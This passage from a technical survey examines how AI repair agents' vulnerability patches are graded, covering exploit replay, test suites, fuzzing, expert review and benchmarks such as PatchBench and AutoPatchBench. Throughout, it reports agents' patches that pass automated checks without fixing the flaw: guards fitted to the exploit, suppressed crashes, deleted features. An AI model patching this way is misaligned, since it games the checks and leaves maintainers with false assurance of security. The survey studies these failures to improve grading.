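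But the agent protected only one of several routines that read arguments. According to Shen and colleagues, a similar assignment to part of an array, instead of a string, still causes an invalid read. An attacker would need to change the original exploit only slightly.

The patch also leaves an error that may not cause a crash. If the first argument happens to be a real array, the agent's check succeeds, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it held the complete list of arguments. The method then works with the wrong values and may return a wrong answer. A second exploit could expose the unprotected routines, but a grader would have to look at the program's output to catch this error.

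Developers sometimes make similar mistakes. Shen and colleagues found a case in ARVO where the supposed fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia had only changed the width of a data type. This altered how the fuzzing harness interpreted its input, so the PoC no longer reached the overflow, which was still there. The change was accepted as the fix because it passed replay, which is a reason to review reference patches by hand even when they pass.

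### The case for keeping the check

PoC replay requires only a working exploit and a program that builds. A maintainer who has just received a crash report from a fuzzer can rerun the PoC immediately, even if the project has no tests. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter comparison with a reference patch isn't possible in ordinary use, because nobody has fixed the vulnerability yet.

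A rejection is also much more trustworthy than an acceptance. If the exploit worked before the patch and still works afterwards, the patch has failed, and no expert needs to read it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes replay-based checks as complete but not sound, meaning that correct patches pass but some incorrect ones do too.

This makes replay a low-effort first filter. In the VulnRepairEval experiments, it reduced 276 attempts to 20 that needed a closer look. The filter becomes less useful as agents get better at testing their own patches. For Codex on SEC-bench, replay removed only eight of 300 attempts. It is still worth the small effort, but later checks must then find nearly all the bad patches.

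Finally, a change near the crash is sometimes the right repair. A missing length check may belong in any of the functions on the crash stack. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack, close to the 69% in SEC-bench. In a double free, a program releases the same memory twice, and Shen and colleagues accept that simply deleting the second release can be a proper fix.

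These percentages may overstate how often the root cause lies on the stack, because developers also sometimes patch symptoms. Still, the amount by which replay alone inflates repair rates must depend heavily on the mix of vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues found that it inflated them by a factor of 1.83 on PatchBench, where every developer fix lies off the stack. That factor shouldn't be used to correct SEC-bench scores, because most of the fixes there lie on the stack.

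## Adding the project's existing tests, and what experts find in patches that pass

A patch can stop an exploit by deleting the feature that the exploit used. Replaying the exploit won't reveal this, so researchers usually also require the project's existing tests to pass. *PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination of checks as widely adopted in software development, and it is also the most common criterion in research on vulnerability repair.

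In the eight-character buffer example, the project might have one test, which calls the function with "Anna" and checks that "Anna" appears on the screen. A patch that empties the function prevents every overflow but fails this test. The earlier patch that refuses only inputs made entirely of A's passes both this test and the PoC, although the flaw is still there. The test shows only that the function still works for short names.

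### Choosing the tests

Tools that repair ordinary bugs usually start from tests, some of which fail because of the bug. Vulnerability repair often starts from a single exploit, and Hu and colleagues note that exploits produced by fuzzing are often hard to turn into test cases. The project's existing tests therefore mostly check normal behavior.

Yu, Guo and colleagues found no dataset with scripts for both the security check and the functional tests, so they gathered the scripts by hand for 178 vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ programs.

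Some of a project's tests may already fail on the vulnerable version, perhaps because an outside library has changed, and a patch shouldn't lose credit for those. Running the suite before applying the patch identifies them. Shen and colleagues instead run the unit tests on the version with the reference patch and require only those that pass. This also excludes any test that the correct fix breaks, such as one that expects the program to accept an input it now refuses.

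Tests that vary between runs are harder to deal with. Suppose ten tests each fail on 2% of runs for reasons unrelated to the patch. A perfect patch then fails at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

Running the suite five times beforehand would miss most of these tests, because each has a 90% chance of passing all five runs. Rerunning a test when it fails works better. If the grader counts a failure only when the same test fails three times in a row, the chance of wrongly rejecting the perfect patch drops below 1 in 10,000. However, a patch that breaks a feature only some of the time may also pass.

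Excluding tests weakens the check. If the only tests that cover the vulnerable file are unreliable and the grader drops them, the grader does little more than replay the exploit.

### Why older tests rarely reach the flaw

The developers had been running these tests on the vulnerable code without discovering the vulnerability. Most tests check that valid input gives the right result, while an exploit typically depends on malformed input, such as a file with an incorrect length field. A test may run the vulnerable function hundreds of times without using the values that cause an overflow. It may also trigger a small overflow and still pass if the project runs its tests without a sanitizer.

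A good patch mainly changes how the program handles malformed input, which the project's existing tests cover least. Yu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that projects often add or update tests along with a fix, which suggests that the existing ones may not be enough.

### PatchAgent and San2Patch

PatchAgent, built by Yu, Guo and colleagues, receives a PoC and a sanitizer report, looks through the code and writes a patch. A verifier then compiles the program, replays the PoC and runs the functional tests. If any step fails, the agent gets the result and tries again, which is another case of oracle reuse.

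The verifier also looks for new memory leaks. Yu, Guo and colleagues added this check because language models sometimes "repaired" a use of freed memory by deleting the line that freed it. The program then behaves as before but uses more and more memory, which ordinary tests seldom detect.

With five different models, PatchAgent repaired 164 of the 178 vulnerabilities (92%), counting a vulnerability as repaired if any model produced an accepted patch. The best single model, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 151 (85%). San2Patch, which writes patches from sanitizer reports, was also evaluated with the exploit and existing tests. PVBench has since re-graded patches from both systems with the developer's fix tests.

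The PatchAgent experiments also give some idea of how much the existing tests add to exploit replay. The original evaluation of ExtractFix, an older repair system, used no functional tests. When Yu, Guo and colleagues ran its patches for 28 vulnerabilities through their own scripts, 21 stopped the exploit, and 16 of those also passed the tests. Exploit replay therefore had a false discovery rate of 5/21, or 24%, and an inflation factor of 1.3. The sample is small and comes from one system, but it suggests that the tests are worth running.

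PatchAgent's own failures suggest the same. Of the 33,336 patches that its verifier rejected, 45% had syntax errors, 49% failed the security test and only 6% failed the functional tests. The last share is small because most bad patches were rejected before the functional tests, but it amounts to about 1,900 patches that had stopped the exploit. If the agent stopped at the first accepted patch for each model and vulnerability, it had 652 accepted patches, so the functional tests rejected roughly three-quarters of the patches that reached them. Many of the rejected patches were probably repeated attempts at the same hard cases, so the share of vulnerabilities affected must be lower.

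### Early reviews of accepted patches

Someone has to read the patches that pass both checks to find out whether they are correct. Hu and colleagues evaluated seven C/C++ repair tools on the 144 vulnerabilities in Vul4C. Tools that analyze the program's semantics produced better patches than tools that learned from examples. Even so, they concluded that the semantic tools' plausible patches did not fix the vulnerabilities, although the patches could help developers fix them. Taken literally, this means that every plausible patch from those tools was wrong.

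Han and colleagues reviewed patches on L-AVRBench and found a reasonable one in only six of 24 combinations of system and vulnerability, which implies a false discovery rate of 75% if each combination counts once. All of these tools are much weaker than current agents, so the figures are poor evidence of how often a modern agent's accepted patch is wrong.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

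Evidence about stronger systems comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, count 63 vulnerabilities in the scored projects. The organisers wrote most of these, basing them on historical ones, so that the language models could not have memorised the fixes.

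A correct patch earned six points if the system submitted it at once and three if it waited until the deadline. An input that triggered a vulnerability earned one or two. The organisers tested patches against the PoCs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's exploit could fail. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post about the flaws planted in the data-transfer program curl, describes the same rule as letting rivals try to break a patch, with the team that submitted it losing points if they succeeded. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on combining several repair agents, reports that the organisers also checked submitted patches by hand after the competition.

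Wrong submissions also reduced a team's total for the project concerned, through a multiplier based on its accuracy there. An accuracy of 50% cost 6% of the total, and an accuracy of 40% cost 13%. If r is the accuracy, both values fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

At 80% accuracy, this formula reduces the score by less than 0.2%, so a team could submit one wrong patch in five and lose almost nothing beyond the points that patch would have earned. That encouraged teams to try difficult repairs, but a maintainer who has to deal with the wrong patch would probably want a harsher penalty.

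### Where "16% to 38%" comes from

In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues write that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and from Claude Code were semantically incorrect, even though these systems could pass all automatic validation. Team Atlanta won the AIxCC final, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The claim comes from a paper by Zhang, Park and colleagues, which contains both percentages, but the two percentages measure different things.

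The 38% comes from an experiment after the competition. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the PoC and sanitizer report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. It had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches in each. Two experts then checked the correctness of the patches that built, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 accepted results (37.7%), which lowered its repair rate from 84% to 52%, an inflation factor of 1.6.

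Zhang, Park and colleagues list 33 vulnerabilities as repaired, which matches the number of results that survived. They therefore seem to count each vulnerability once, as repaired if any of the three runs produced a correct patch. If so, the share of wrong patches in a single run could be higher than 38%.

The 16% comes from the competition. Team Atlanta had 37 scored patch submissions, of which 83.8% were correct and six were wrong. Its system ran the project's tests and all the PoCs it knew about before submitting. But the organisers also had the other teams' PoCs, so some of the six patches may have been rejected for failing one of those, without any expert judgement. With 37 submissions, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 31%.

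Shen and colleagues repeat their source fairly, because Zhang, Park and colleagues also describe the competition figure as semantic incorrectness, but only the 38% measures how many patches experts reject after they have stopped the exploit and passed the tests. The quoted range also leaves out a higher rate from the same experiment. Experts rejected 26 of the 57 results (46%) that passed both checks from MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Team Atlanta's full system probably did better in the competition because it combined eight agents and checked their patches against more exploits before submitting.

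The rejected patches had faults that the tests missed. One patch for an image library produced the wrong colors along edges. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked that they were safe. To stop infinite loops, agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch caused a memory leak by removing a call that releases memory, the same mistake that PatchAgent's extra check is meant to catch.

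### Team Atlanta's review of 630 patches

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer systems on the same 63 vulnerabilities. It covers four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro). Copilot ran with all five models and each of the others ran only with its own company's models, giving ten configurations and 630 results. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability. If a patch failed to compile, failed a test or didn't stop the PoC, the agent saw the error message before trying again.

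The best configurations repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, and about 20% of their accepted patches were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36 correctly, and about 40% of their accepted patches were wrong. Together, the exploit and the existing tests overstated the repair rate by an inflation factor of roughly 1.25 for the best agents and 1.7 for the weakest. The model mattered more than the agent program. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly increased both the number of correct repairs and the share of accepted patches that were correct.

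Team Atlanta compares these results with the 33 correct repairs Claude Code made in 2025. The 2025 result seems to combine three runs, while each new configuration ran only once, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

In all, the reviewers found 145 patches that had passed every automatic check but were wrong. The table shows the kinds of error, and a patch can appear in more than one row.

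| Error | Patches | Share of the 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior changed or broken | 55 | 38% |
| Crash suppressed, root cause left in place | 38 | 26% |
| Right defect, but the added check is too weak or incomplete | 28 | 19% |
| Wrong function or data type used | 15 | 10% |
| Unsuitable security measure | 15 | 10% |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | 3% |

The most common error among patches that passed the existing tests is broken behavior, which those tests are meant to catch. In several cases the agent correctly checked for a missing value but then left the function early, skipping work the program still needed to do.

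Other errors involved project-specific knowledge. In one challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the flaw came from trusting the length value in a packet, which an attacker controls. Many agents wrote patches that still relied on that value. A test that uses only packets with correct length values cannot expose this mistake.

The 145 wrong patches came from only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. If they had been spread at random over the 630 results, about 58 vulnerabilities would have had at least one. Different agents evidently tend to produce wrong patches for the same vulnerabilities, so running ten agents on 63 vulnerabilities provides much less evidence than 630 independent results would. The same agents could have a much lower share of wrong patches on a benchmark with fewer of these difficult cases.

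### Expert review as a standard

All these false discovery rates depend on the experts being right. Experts can notice errors that nobody has written a test for, and for now they have no obvious replacement. But their verdicts are hard to check.

Reading patches is slow. In the experiment by Zhang, Park and colleagues, generating Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees, and checking them by hand took one person a week. Checking MultiRetrieval's patches took another week. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because of this effort, so chance could have affected the results. The best configurations had about 56 accepted patches each, which gives a measured error share of 20% a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way, too wide for small differences between agents to mean much.

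Once reviewers have judged a set of patches, researchers can reuse the verdicts. Team Atlanta asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the best of several accepted patches for the same vulnerability, without telling it which were correct, and used the existing verdicts to score its choices. For almost every number of candidates, it chose correct patches more often than any single agent had produced them, and three candidates were usually enough. Reviewers still have to read any patches that a new agent writes.

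Team Atlanta's criteria also require judgment. The team calls a patch semantically incorrect if it suppresses the crash but introduces a new bug or unexpectedly changes what the program does. When the input is malformed, two developers may reasonably disagree about which changes are unexpected. An outsider cannot repeat the classification without detailed written rules and the individual verdicts. Team Atlanta plans to publish its results for each vulnerability once the competition material is public.

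It is also unclear how well reviewers agree. Team Atlanta had a second check for 456 of the 630 patches and lists four as controversial, but those are only the disputes that remained, and the reviewers may have settled others by discussion. A second reviewer who already knows the first verdict is also more likely to accept it. A better measure would have two people judge every patch separately, without knowing which agent wrote it, and report how often they agreed before discussing it. Several researchers also worked on both reviews, so the similar results don't show that a different group would apply the same standard.

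Reviewers may also reject a correct patch because it differs from the fix they have in mind. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a study of ordinary software bugs, explains that a patch is hard to compare with the developers' fix when the two use different code. The study lists each patch's changes in behavior and matches those that affect the same behavior. This takes more work than comparing the code directly, but it is fairer to unfamiliar solutions.

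Some of Team Atlanta's categories leave room for this kind of error. The reviewers counted a patch as wrong if it reset an invalid pointer where the program crashed instead of initialising it properly in the shared function that should have set it. Such a patch is incomplete if other parts of the program can still reach the bad pointer, but otherwise it has removed the vulnerability, even if the maintainers may dislike the method. In a challenge based on the logging library Log4j2, many agents restricted remote lookups to certain protocols, while the reviewers considered disabling the lookups to be the correct fix. A working attack over one of the allowed protocols would be stronger evidence that the restriction is inadequate than another reviewer's opinion.

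## Generating new inputs and comparing program behaviour

A reviewer who suspects that a patch is incomplete can use a fuzzer to search for another input that defeats it. The fuzzer makes many altered copies of one crashing file and runs the program on each. A sound patch must prevent the crash for every copy that crashes the vulnerable program. On the harmless copies, the patched program should behave like a correctly repaired one.

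A grader needs to test a patched program on both fuzzed inputs and harmless files. If the patch makes the program reject every file, fuzzing won't crash it, and only a test on harmless files will show that the patch broke it.

### How one exploit yields many inputs

*Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, 2020) uses a small made-up program that reads three numbers: a memory size, a number of characters to write, and a command, where 2 means "write". The program reserves the requested amount for sizes up to 10 and twice that amount for larger sizes, without checking that the characters will fit. The exploit is 10, 15, 2, which writes 15 characters into space for 10.

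Suppose a hypothetical patch limits every write to ten characters. Two inputs close to the exploit show what is wrong with it.

| Input | Vulnerable program | Sound patch | Ten-character limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 2 (the exploit) | Overflow | Refuses | Writes 10 |
| 5, 9, 2 | Overflow | Refuses | Overflow |
| 20, 18, 2 | Writes 18 | Writes 18 | Writes 10 |

The patch stops the exploit, but an attacker can still cause an overflow by requesting less memory. It also cuts short a harmless request that the original program handled correctly.

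ConcFuzz, a fuzzer by Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, searches for inputs of this kind. It records the branches, or points where the program chooses between paths, that the exploit passes through. For each branch, it tries to keep the input bytes that lead the program there and changes others at random. Some of the new inputs still crash the program, while others leave the exploit's path just before the crash. Ordinary fuzzers try to reach as much of the program as possible, so they spend most of their time away from this path. ConcFuzz was designed to find good places for a patch, but its inputs are also suitable for grading patches.

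### AutoPatchBench

Meta's AutoPatchBench checks patches by fuzzing and by comparison with the reference patch. Meta announced the benchmark with 136 cases, but its *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark* lists 142, so two published results may not cover quite the same vulnerabilities.

The patched program must first build and no longer fail on the proof-of-concept input. The grader then fuzzes the program for ten minutes, using the harness that originally found the bug, and rejects the patch if the program crashes. Finally, it runs fuzzer-generated inputs through the patched program and the reference version, and uses a debugger to compare their internal values.

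Deciding where to compare is difficult because the AI system and the developers may have changed different functions. The grader looks for the nearest function that leads to both changes and pauses the program in that function's caller. If the developers changed `read_header`, the AI system changed `copy_name`, and `load_file` calls both, the grader pauses in the function that called `load_file`. It compares arguments, local variables and return values there.

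Some values differ for reasons unrelated to the patch, so the grader runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs, along with any field whose name contains "build" or "time". If the debugger times out on both versions, the grader treats their behavior as the same. In some cases the PoC never reached the chosen function in the reference version, so the grader had no values to compare for that input.

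Meta tried the benchmark on a subset of 113 simpler cases, each with its root cause in a single function. The table shows results for the patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick.

| Check | Patches remaining | Share of the 113 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and stops the PoC | 73 | 65% |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
| Matches the reference version's state | 12 | 11% |
| Accepted by security experts | 5 | 4% |

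Testing patches with the PoC alone inflated the repair rate about 6-fold (73/12) relative to the full automatic procedure and nearly 15-fold relative to the experts' assessment. Gemini 1.5 Pro's repair rate dropped similarly, from 61.1% to 5.3%.

These factors are so large partly because the repair system was basic. It could rewrite only one function from the call stack, and it kept trying until the PoC no longer caused a crash. Meta found that when the models had to retry within the same conversation, they more often stopped the crash without fixing the bug, for example by removing the code that crashed. Both models are also far behind current ones.

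The experts reviewed all 44 patches that survived fuzzing and rejected 39. The state comparison had caught 32 of those 39 (82%), yet 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong, a false discovery rate of 58%. So few of the 44 patches were good that the 7 bad ones it missed outnumbered them. If half of the patches reaching this check had been good, the same catch rate would have given a false discovery rate of only about 15%. The false discovery rate therefore depends on who wrote the patches as well as on the check.

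The benchmark reports a patch as "correct" if it passes both fuzzing and the comparison. More than half of the Llama 4 Maverick patches reported as correct were incorrect.

### When equivalent programs differ inside

All five patches that the experts accepted had also passed the comparison. With so few patches, though, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about one half. The experts also judged the patches against the developers' fixes, as the comparison did, so they may have shared some of its bias against unfamiliar solutions.

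Shen and colleagues object to the method itself, because two programs that behave identically can have different internal values. For example, a function might read a file's header into a record. When the header is malformed, one patch clears the record before returning an error, while another returns the same error but leaves the record half-filled. The caller then discards the record in both versions. A user would see no difference, but a debugger that pauses before the caller discards the record would show one.

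Comparing only the program's final output avoids this problem, but a difference in output is still not always an error. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that two patches may return different outputs that are both permissible, or treat an unspecified input differently. They consider a difference strong evidence of an error when the input meets the task's preconditions and the requirements determine the correct output. Fuzzed files often meet neither condition, because many are malformed in ways the requirements don't cover.

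### How PatchBench selects its bugs

Shen and colleagues drew PatchBench's 213 tasks from 32 projects and kept only bugs whose fix lies off the crash stack.

They also required the program to reach the faulty code by a fairly different route from the one that leads to the crash. For each bug, they recorded the call stack when the PoC first reached the developers' fix and compared it with the crash stack. The overlap score is the number of functions on both stacks divided by the number on at least one. For example, the program might reach the fix with `main`, `parse_file` and `read_header` on the stack, and crash with `main`, `parse_file`, `draw_image` and `copy_row`. The stacks share two of five functions, giving a score of 0.4, which is within the limit of 0.5.

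Each project also needed a working fuzzer and a unit-test suite that could still run. To limit the use of memorised fixes, the researchers moved the vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code.

### How PatchBench tests a patch

The fuzzing runs in two ten-minute stages. ConcFuzz first searches near the exploit's path, and then the project's usual fuzzer explores more widely. ConcFuzz found most of the additional crashing inputs, with a median of 33 per vulnerability compared with 4 for the second stage. Shen and colleagues argue that AutoPatchBench's single undirected stage rarely finds new PoCs, which is consistent with these numbers. However, AutoPatchBench's fuzzing rejected 29 of Llama 4 Maverick's 73 patches, so it can catch weak ones.

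PatchBench fuzzes the vulnerable version of the program, whereas AutoPatchBench fuzzes each patched version. PatchBench therefore tests every agent's patch on the same inputs, which makes comparisons fairer. The disadvantage is that its fuzzer never runs the agent's new code, so it can't search for crashes that only that code causes.

The grader sorts the inputs by running each one on the vulnerable version and on the version with the reference patch. An input goes into the crashing set if it triggers the reported error in the vulnerable version but not in the reference version. It goes into the harmless set if neither version produces a sanitizer error.

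To pass the security check, a patch must prevent sanitizer errors on every input in the crashing set, which includes the original PoC. The patched program may reject the input or process it safely.

The grader is stricter on harmless inputs. The patched program must produce no sanitizer error and give the same output as the reference version. It must also pass the project's unit tests.

The output is whatever the harness obtains after processing an input, such as a decoded value, a parsed object or the contents of a file. Shen and colleagues modified each harness to record this output. They run the reference version three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies.

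Some programs reject almost every fuzzed file, so every version would return the same failure signal and the comparison would be meaningless. This happened with RDKit, a chemistry library that reads molecules in a particular file format, so the researchers wrapped the fuzzed bytes in the minimum structure that the format requires. Each task needs only one harmless input with a comparable output, so the check could be much weaker for some tasks than for others.

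### Results for 11 agents

The tests covered eight combinations of general-purpose agents and models, along with the three best systems from the AIxCC final: Atlantis (Team Atlanta), Buttercup (Trail of Bits) and RoboDuck (Theori). In the table, "solved" means a patch passed all the checks. The inflation factors for individual agents are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Solved | PoC rate / solved rate |
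|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 1.64 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 1.69 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 1.72 |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 1.90 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 1.94 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 1.77 |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 1.69 |
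| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 2.27 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 2.26 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 1.83 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 1.57 |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 1.83 |

On average, the PoC alone inflated the repair rate by a factor of 1.83, which corresponds to a false discovery rate of 45%. Shen and colleagues don't divide this factor between their checks, but the averages make a rough division possible by arithmetic:

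83.1 / 65.9 ≈ 1.26 for the additional crashing inputs

65.9 / 45.3 ≈ 1.45 for behavior on harmless inputs and in unit tests

These factors multiply to 1.83. Broken behavior therefore accounts for more of the inflation than missed attacks do. This order of checking probably understates the share due to broken behavior, because a patch that fails both kinds of check counts only towards the first factor.

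RoboDuck has the lowest inflation factor but also solves the fewest tasks, so a low factor does not mean an agent is good. RoboDuck often failed to deliver a patch that stopped even the PoC, so its PoC rate had less room to fall.

A patch can also preserve behavior without fixing the vulnerability. RoboDuck passed the checks on harmless inputs and unit tests in 51.6% of tasks, but it stopped the PoC in fewer. A patch that barely changes the program can do well on these checks because the vulnerable program usually handles harmless inputs correctly.

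The stricter checks also changed the ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth by PoC rate, two percentage points behind the best agent, but eighth by solved rate. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped far fewer PoCs but solved about four more of the 213 tasks, a difference that chance could explain. The gap in solved rate between GPT-5 and the three leading agents is too wide to be due to chance, but it barely shows in their PoC rates.

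When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's solved rate rose only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven tasks went unsolved by any of the 11 agents.

### The effect of comparing outputs

On average, 95.7% of patches caused no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, while 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% passed the output comparison. Patches that damage a program therefore usually do so without making it crash.

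Shen and colleagues also calculated the results without the output comparison but with the other checks. The solved rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.7 to 11.3 points for individual agents, which implies an average of 53.4% and an inflation factor of 1.56. A benchmark using only additional crashing inputs and existing unit tests would therefore have revealed much of the problem, but would still have accepted many patches that change the program's output.

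The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, to check whether any were good and merely differed from the reference. They judged every one to be wrong. This is better evidence than AutoPatchBench's five good patches, although the researchers were judging their own grading method and reviewed only one agent's patches. They report no similar review of patches that failed only the unit tests.

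### What the rejected patches did

Shen and colleagues counted the faults in three agents' patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check. The most common fault for each agent was adding a guard near the crash, such as a length check or an early return, that blocked the original input but not every other route to the same flaw. This occurred in 41 of 81 patches for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

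Other patches stopped the crash on every crashing input but left the program's results wrong. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop over a model's faces failed to advance its counter when it skipped an invalid face, which later caused an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This removed the overflow, so a grader that checked only for crashes would have accepted the patch, but the library now returned a different number of faces and arranged the model differently from the reference version.

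Some agents deleted the feature that contained the flaw. Checks so broad that they also refused valid files were less common, because agents usually fitted their checks too closely to the PoC.

### Why the factor of 1.83 doesn't transfer

Because every PatchBench fix lies off the crash stack, dividing an ordinary benchmark's PoC rate by 1.83 would probably penalise good patches.

Easier bugs don't guarantee a smaller inflation factor, though. AutoPatchBench's subset was simpler, but its factor was about 6 because a weak repair system had produced the patches. The factor depends on the bugs and repair systems tested, and even within PatchBench it ranges from 1.57 to 2.27.

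### Bad patches that pass every check

A manual review found that 6.8% of Atlantis's accepted patches (about seven of 103) and 7.1% of Codex's (about nine of 126) left the root cause partly unfixed. Excluding these patches would lower Codex's solved rate from 59.2% to about 55%. According to Shen and colleagues, the patches also changed the surrounding program state too much, in ways that no test input exercised.

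Fuzzing cannot reach every path, and how much it reaches varies greatly between programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the AIxCC vulnerabilities, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness. Over three runs, it found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often required structured inputs such as valid XML, which random changes easily break. Many of the Java flaws also caused timeouts or used up memory, which makes them hard to find by fuzzing.

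A grader has the advantage of starting from a working exploit, so these figures don't directly measure how many bad patches it would miss. But they are a reason not to trust a patch to a Java program just because ten minutes of fuzzing found no problems. The question doesn't arise for AutoPatchBench and PatchBench, which use only C and C++.

### Comparing with the vulnerable program

A maintainer with a newly discovered vulnerability has no reference patch. In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) therefore compare the patched program with the vulnerable one. If the vulnerable program handles an input without a sanitizer error, they expect the patched program to behave the same way on that input.

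One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The vulnerable program converted a name into a number and used the number as a position in a table, without checking that the position existed. One bad patch added a length check but also reversed an earlier test, so the program refused every valid name. The patch stopped the proof of concept (PoC) and passed the project's tests. Any valid name exposes the mistake, because the vulnerable program creates a file for it and the patched program doesn't.

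Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that all stopped the PoC. Of these, 134 were the developers' patches or equivalent ones, and 251 were bad patches that the researchers made by introducing small errors, such as reversed conditions. Running harmless inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the bad patches. Comparing behaviour caught 64%, but it also flagged 18% of the good patches.

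Simple changes to the PoC's bytes caught only 10% of the bad patches. The share rose to 64% when Claude Opus 4.6 studied each patch, described inputs that might make the patch misbehave, and then produced them. The bad patches were short fixes with artificial errors, so the method might do better or worse on agents' real mistakes.

DeepDiff compares the values written to variables inside the affected function, so it can also flag an equivalent patch, such as one that renames a variable. Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses in this analysis. Other false alarms arise because developers sometimes change harmless behavior on purpose.

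In another OpenSC vulnerability, the code released some memory when an operation succeeded and then used that memory again. The developers changed the condition so that the program releases the memory and returns an error when the operation fails. The vulnerable version ignored the failure and continued without crashing, so DeepDiff treats the new error as an unwanted change, although the developers intended it.

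The mruby flaw raises the same problem, because a correct repair must change some wrong results that never caused a crash. For this reason, Shen and colleagues prefer the reference version for benchmarks and suggest the vulnerable version as a weaker substitute in ordinary use. Sarker and Lahiri likewise recommend giving the flagged input to a developer, who can decide whether the change was intended.

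Developers waste more time on false alarms when fewer of the patches are bad. At the measured rates, if 50 of 100 patches are bad, DeepDiff flags about 32 bad ones and 9 good ones. If only 10 are bad, it flags about 6 bad ones and 16 good ones.

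## Testing the patch against exploits it has not seen

Fuzzing is less useful for path traversal and injection flaws, because they usually don't crash the program. In a path traversal, the attacker chooses a file name that leads the program outside its intended folder. In an injection, the program treats the attacker's text as part of a command, a database query or a web page. As in VulnRepairEval, the grader needs real attacks with a visible effect, such as a new file in the wrong folder, and somebody has to write them.

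### Why the grader needs its own exploits

Suppose a program unpacks archives, and the PoC is an archive containing a file called `../notes.txt`. The two dots stand for the folder above, so the file lands outside the target folder. A patch that refuses names beginning with two dots stops this attack, but a file called `photos/../../notes.txt` still lands outside it. If the agent tested its patch against the PoC, replaying it adds almost no evidence that the patch works. A held-out exploit with the second file name would expose the mistake.

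Giving a model an exploit can also make its patch narrower. Iranmanesh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, repair a path traversal vulnerability in the Java library Hutool. When the model had only a description of the route the suspect data takes through the code, its patch blocked four of five held-out exploits. When it also had a working exploit, it repaired only the route that exploit used, and its patch blocked one of the five. Across the whole benchmark, though, supplying one exploit made no clear difference.

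### Two fixes for one path check

A held-out exploit is useful only if a correct patch would block it, and most benchmarks rely on the developers' fix to decide whether one would. The Java library plexus-utils, which is common in projects built with Maven, shows the risk of trusting that fix too much. The library had the same kind of archive flaw as in the example above. In 2016 its developers added a check that accepted a file only if its full path began with the path of the target folder.

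If the target folder is `/tmp/x/target`, this check correctly refuses `/tmp/notes.txt`. But it accepts `/tmp/x/target_old/notes.txt`, which is in a neighbouring folder but begins with the same characters. In 2025 the developers changed the check to convert both paths to a standard form and require a separator after the folder's name. The program now refuses `/tmp/x/target_old/notes.txt` because it does not begin with `/tmp/x/target/`. The gap had remained for more than nine years and has its own CVE record, CVE-2025-67030.

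A grader that used the 2016 fix as its reference patch would have accepted another patch with the same mistake. If it also compared the patched program's output with the reference version's, it might have rejected a better patch for refusing a file that the reference version unpacked.

### Exploits that survive the official fix

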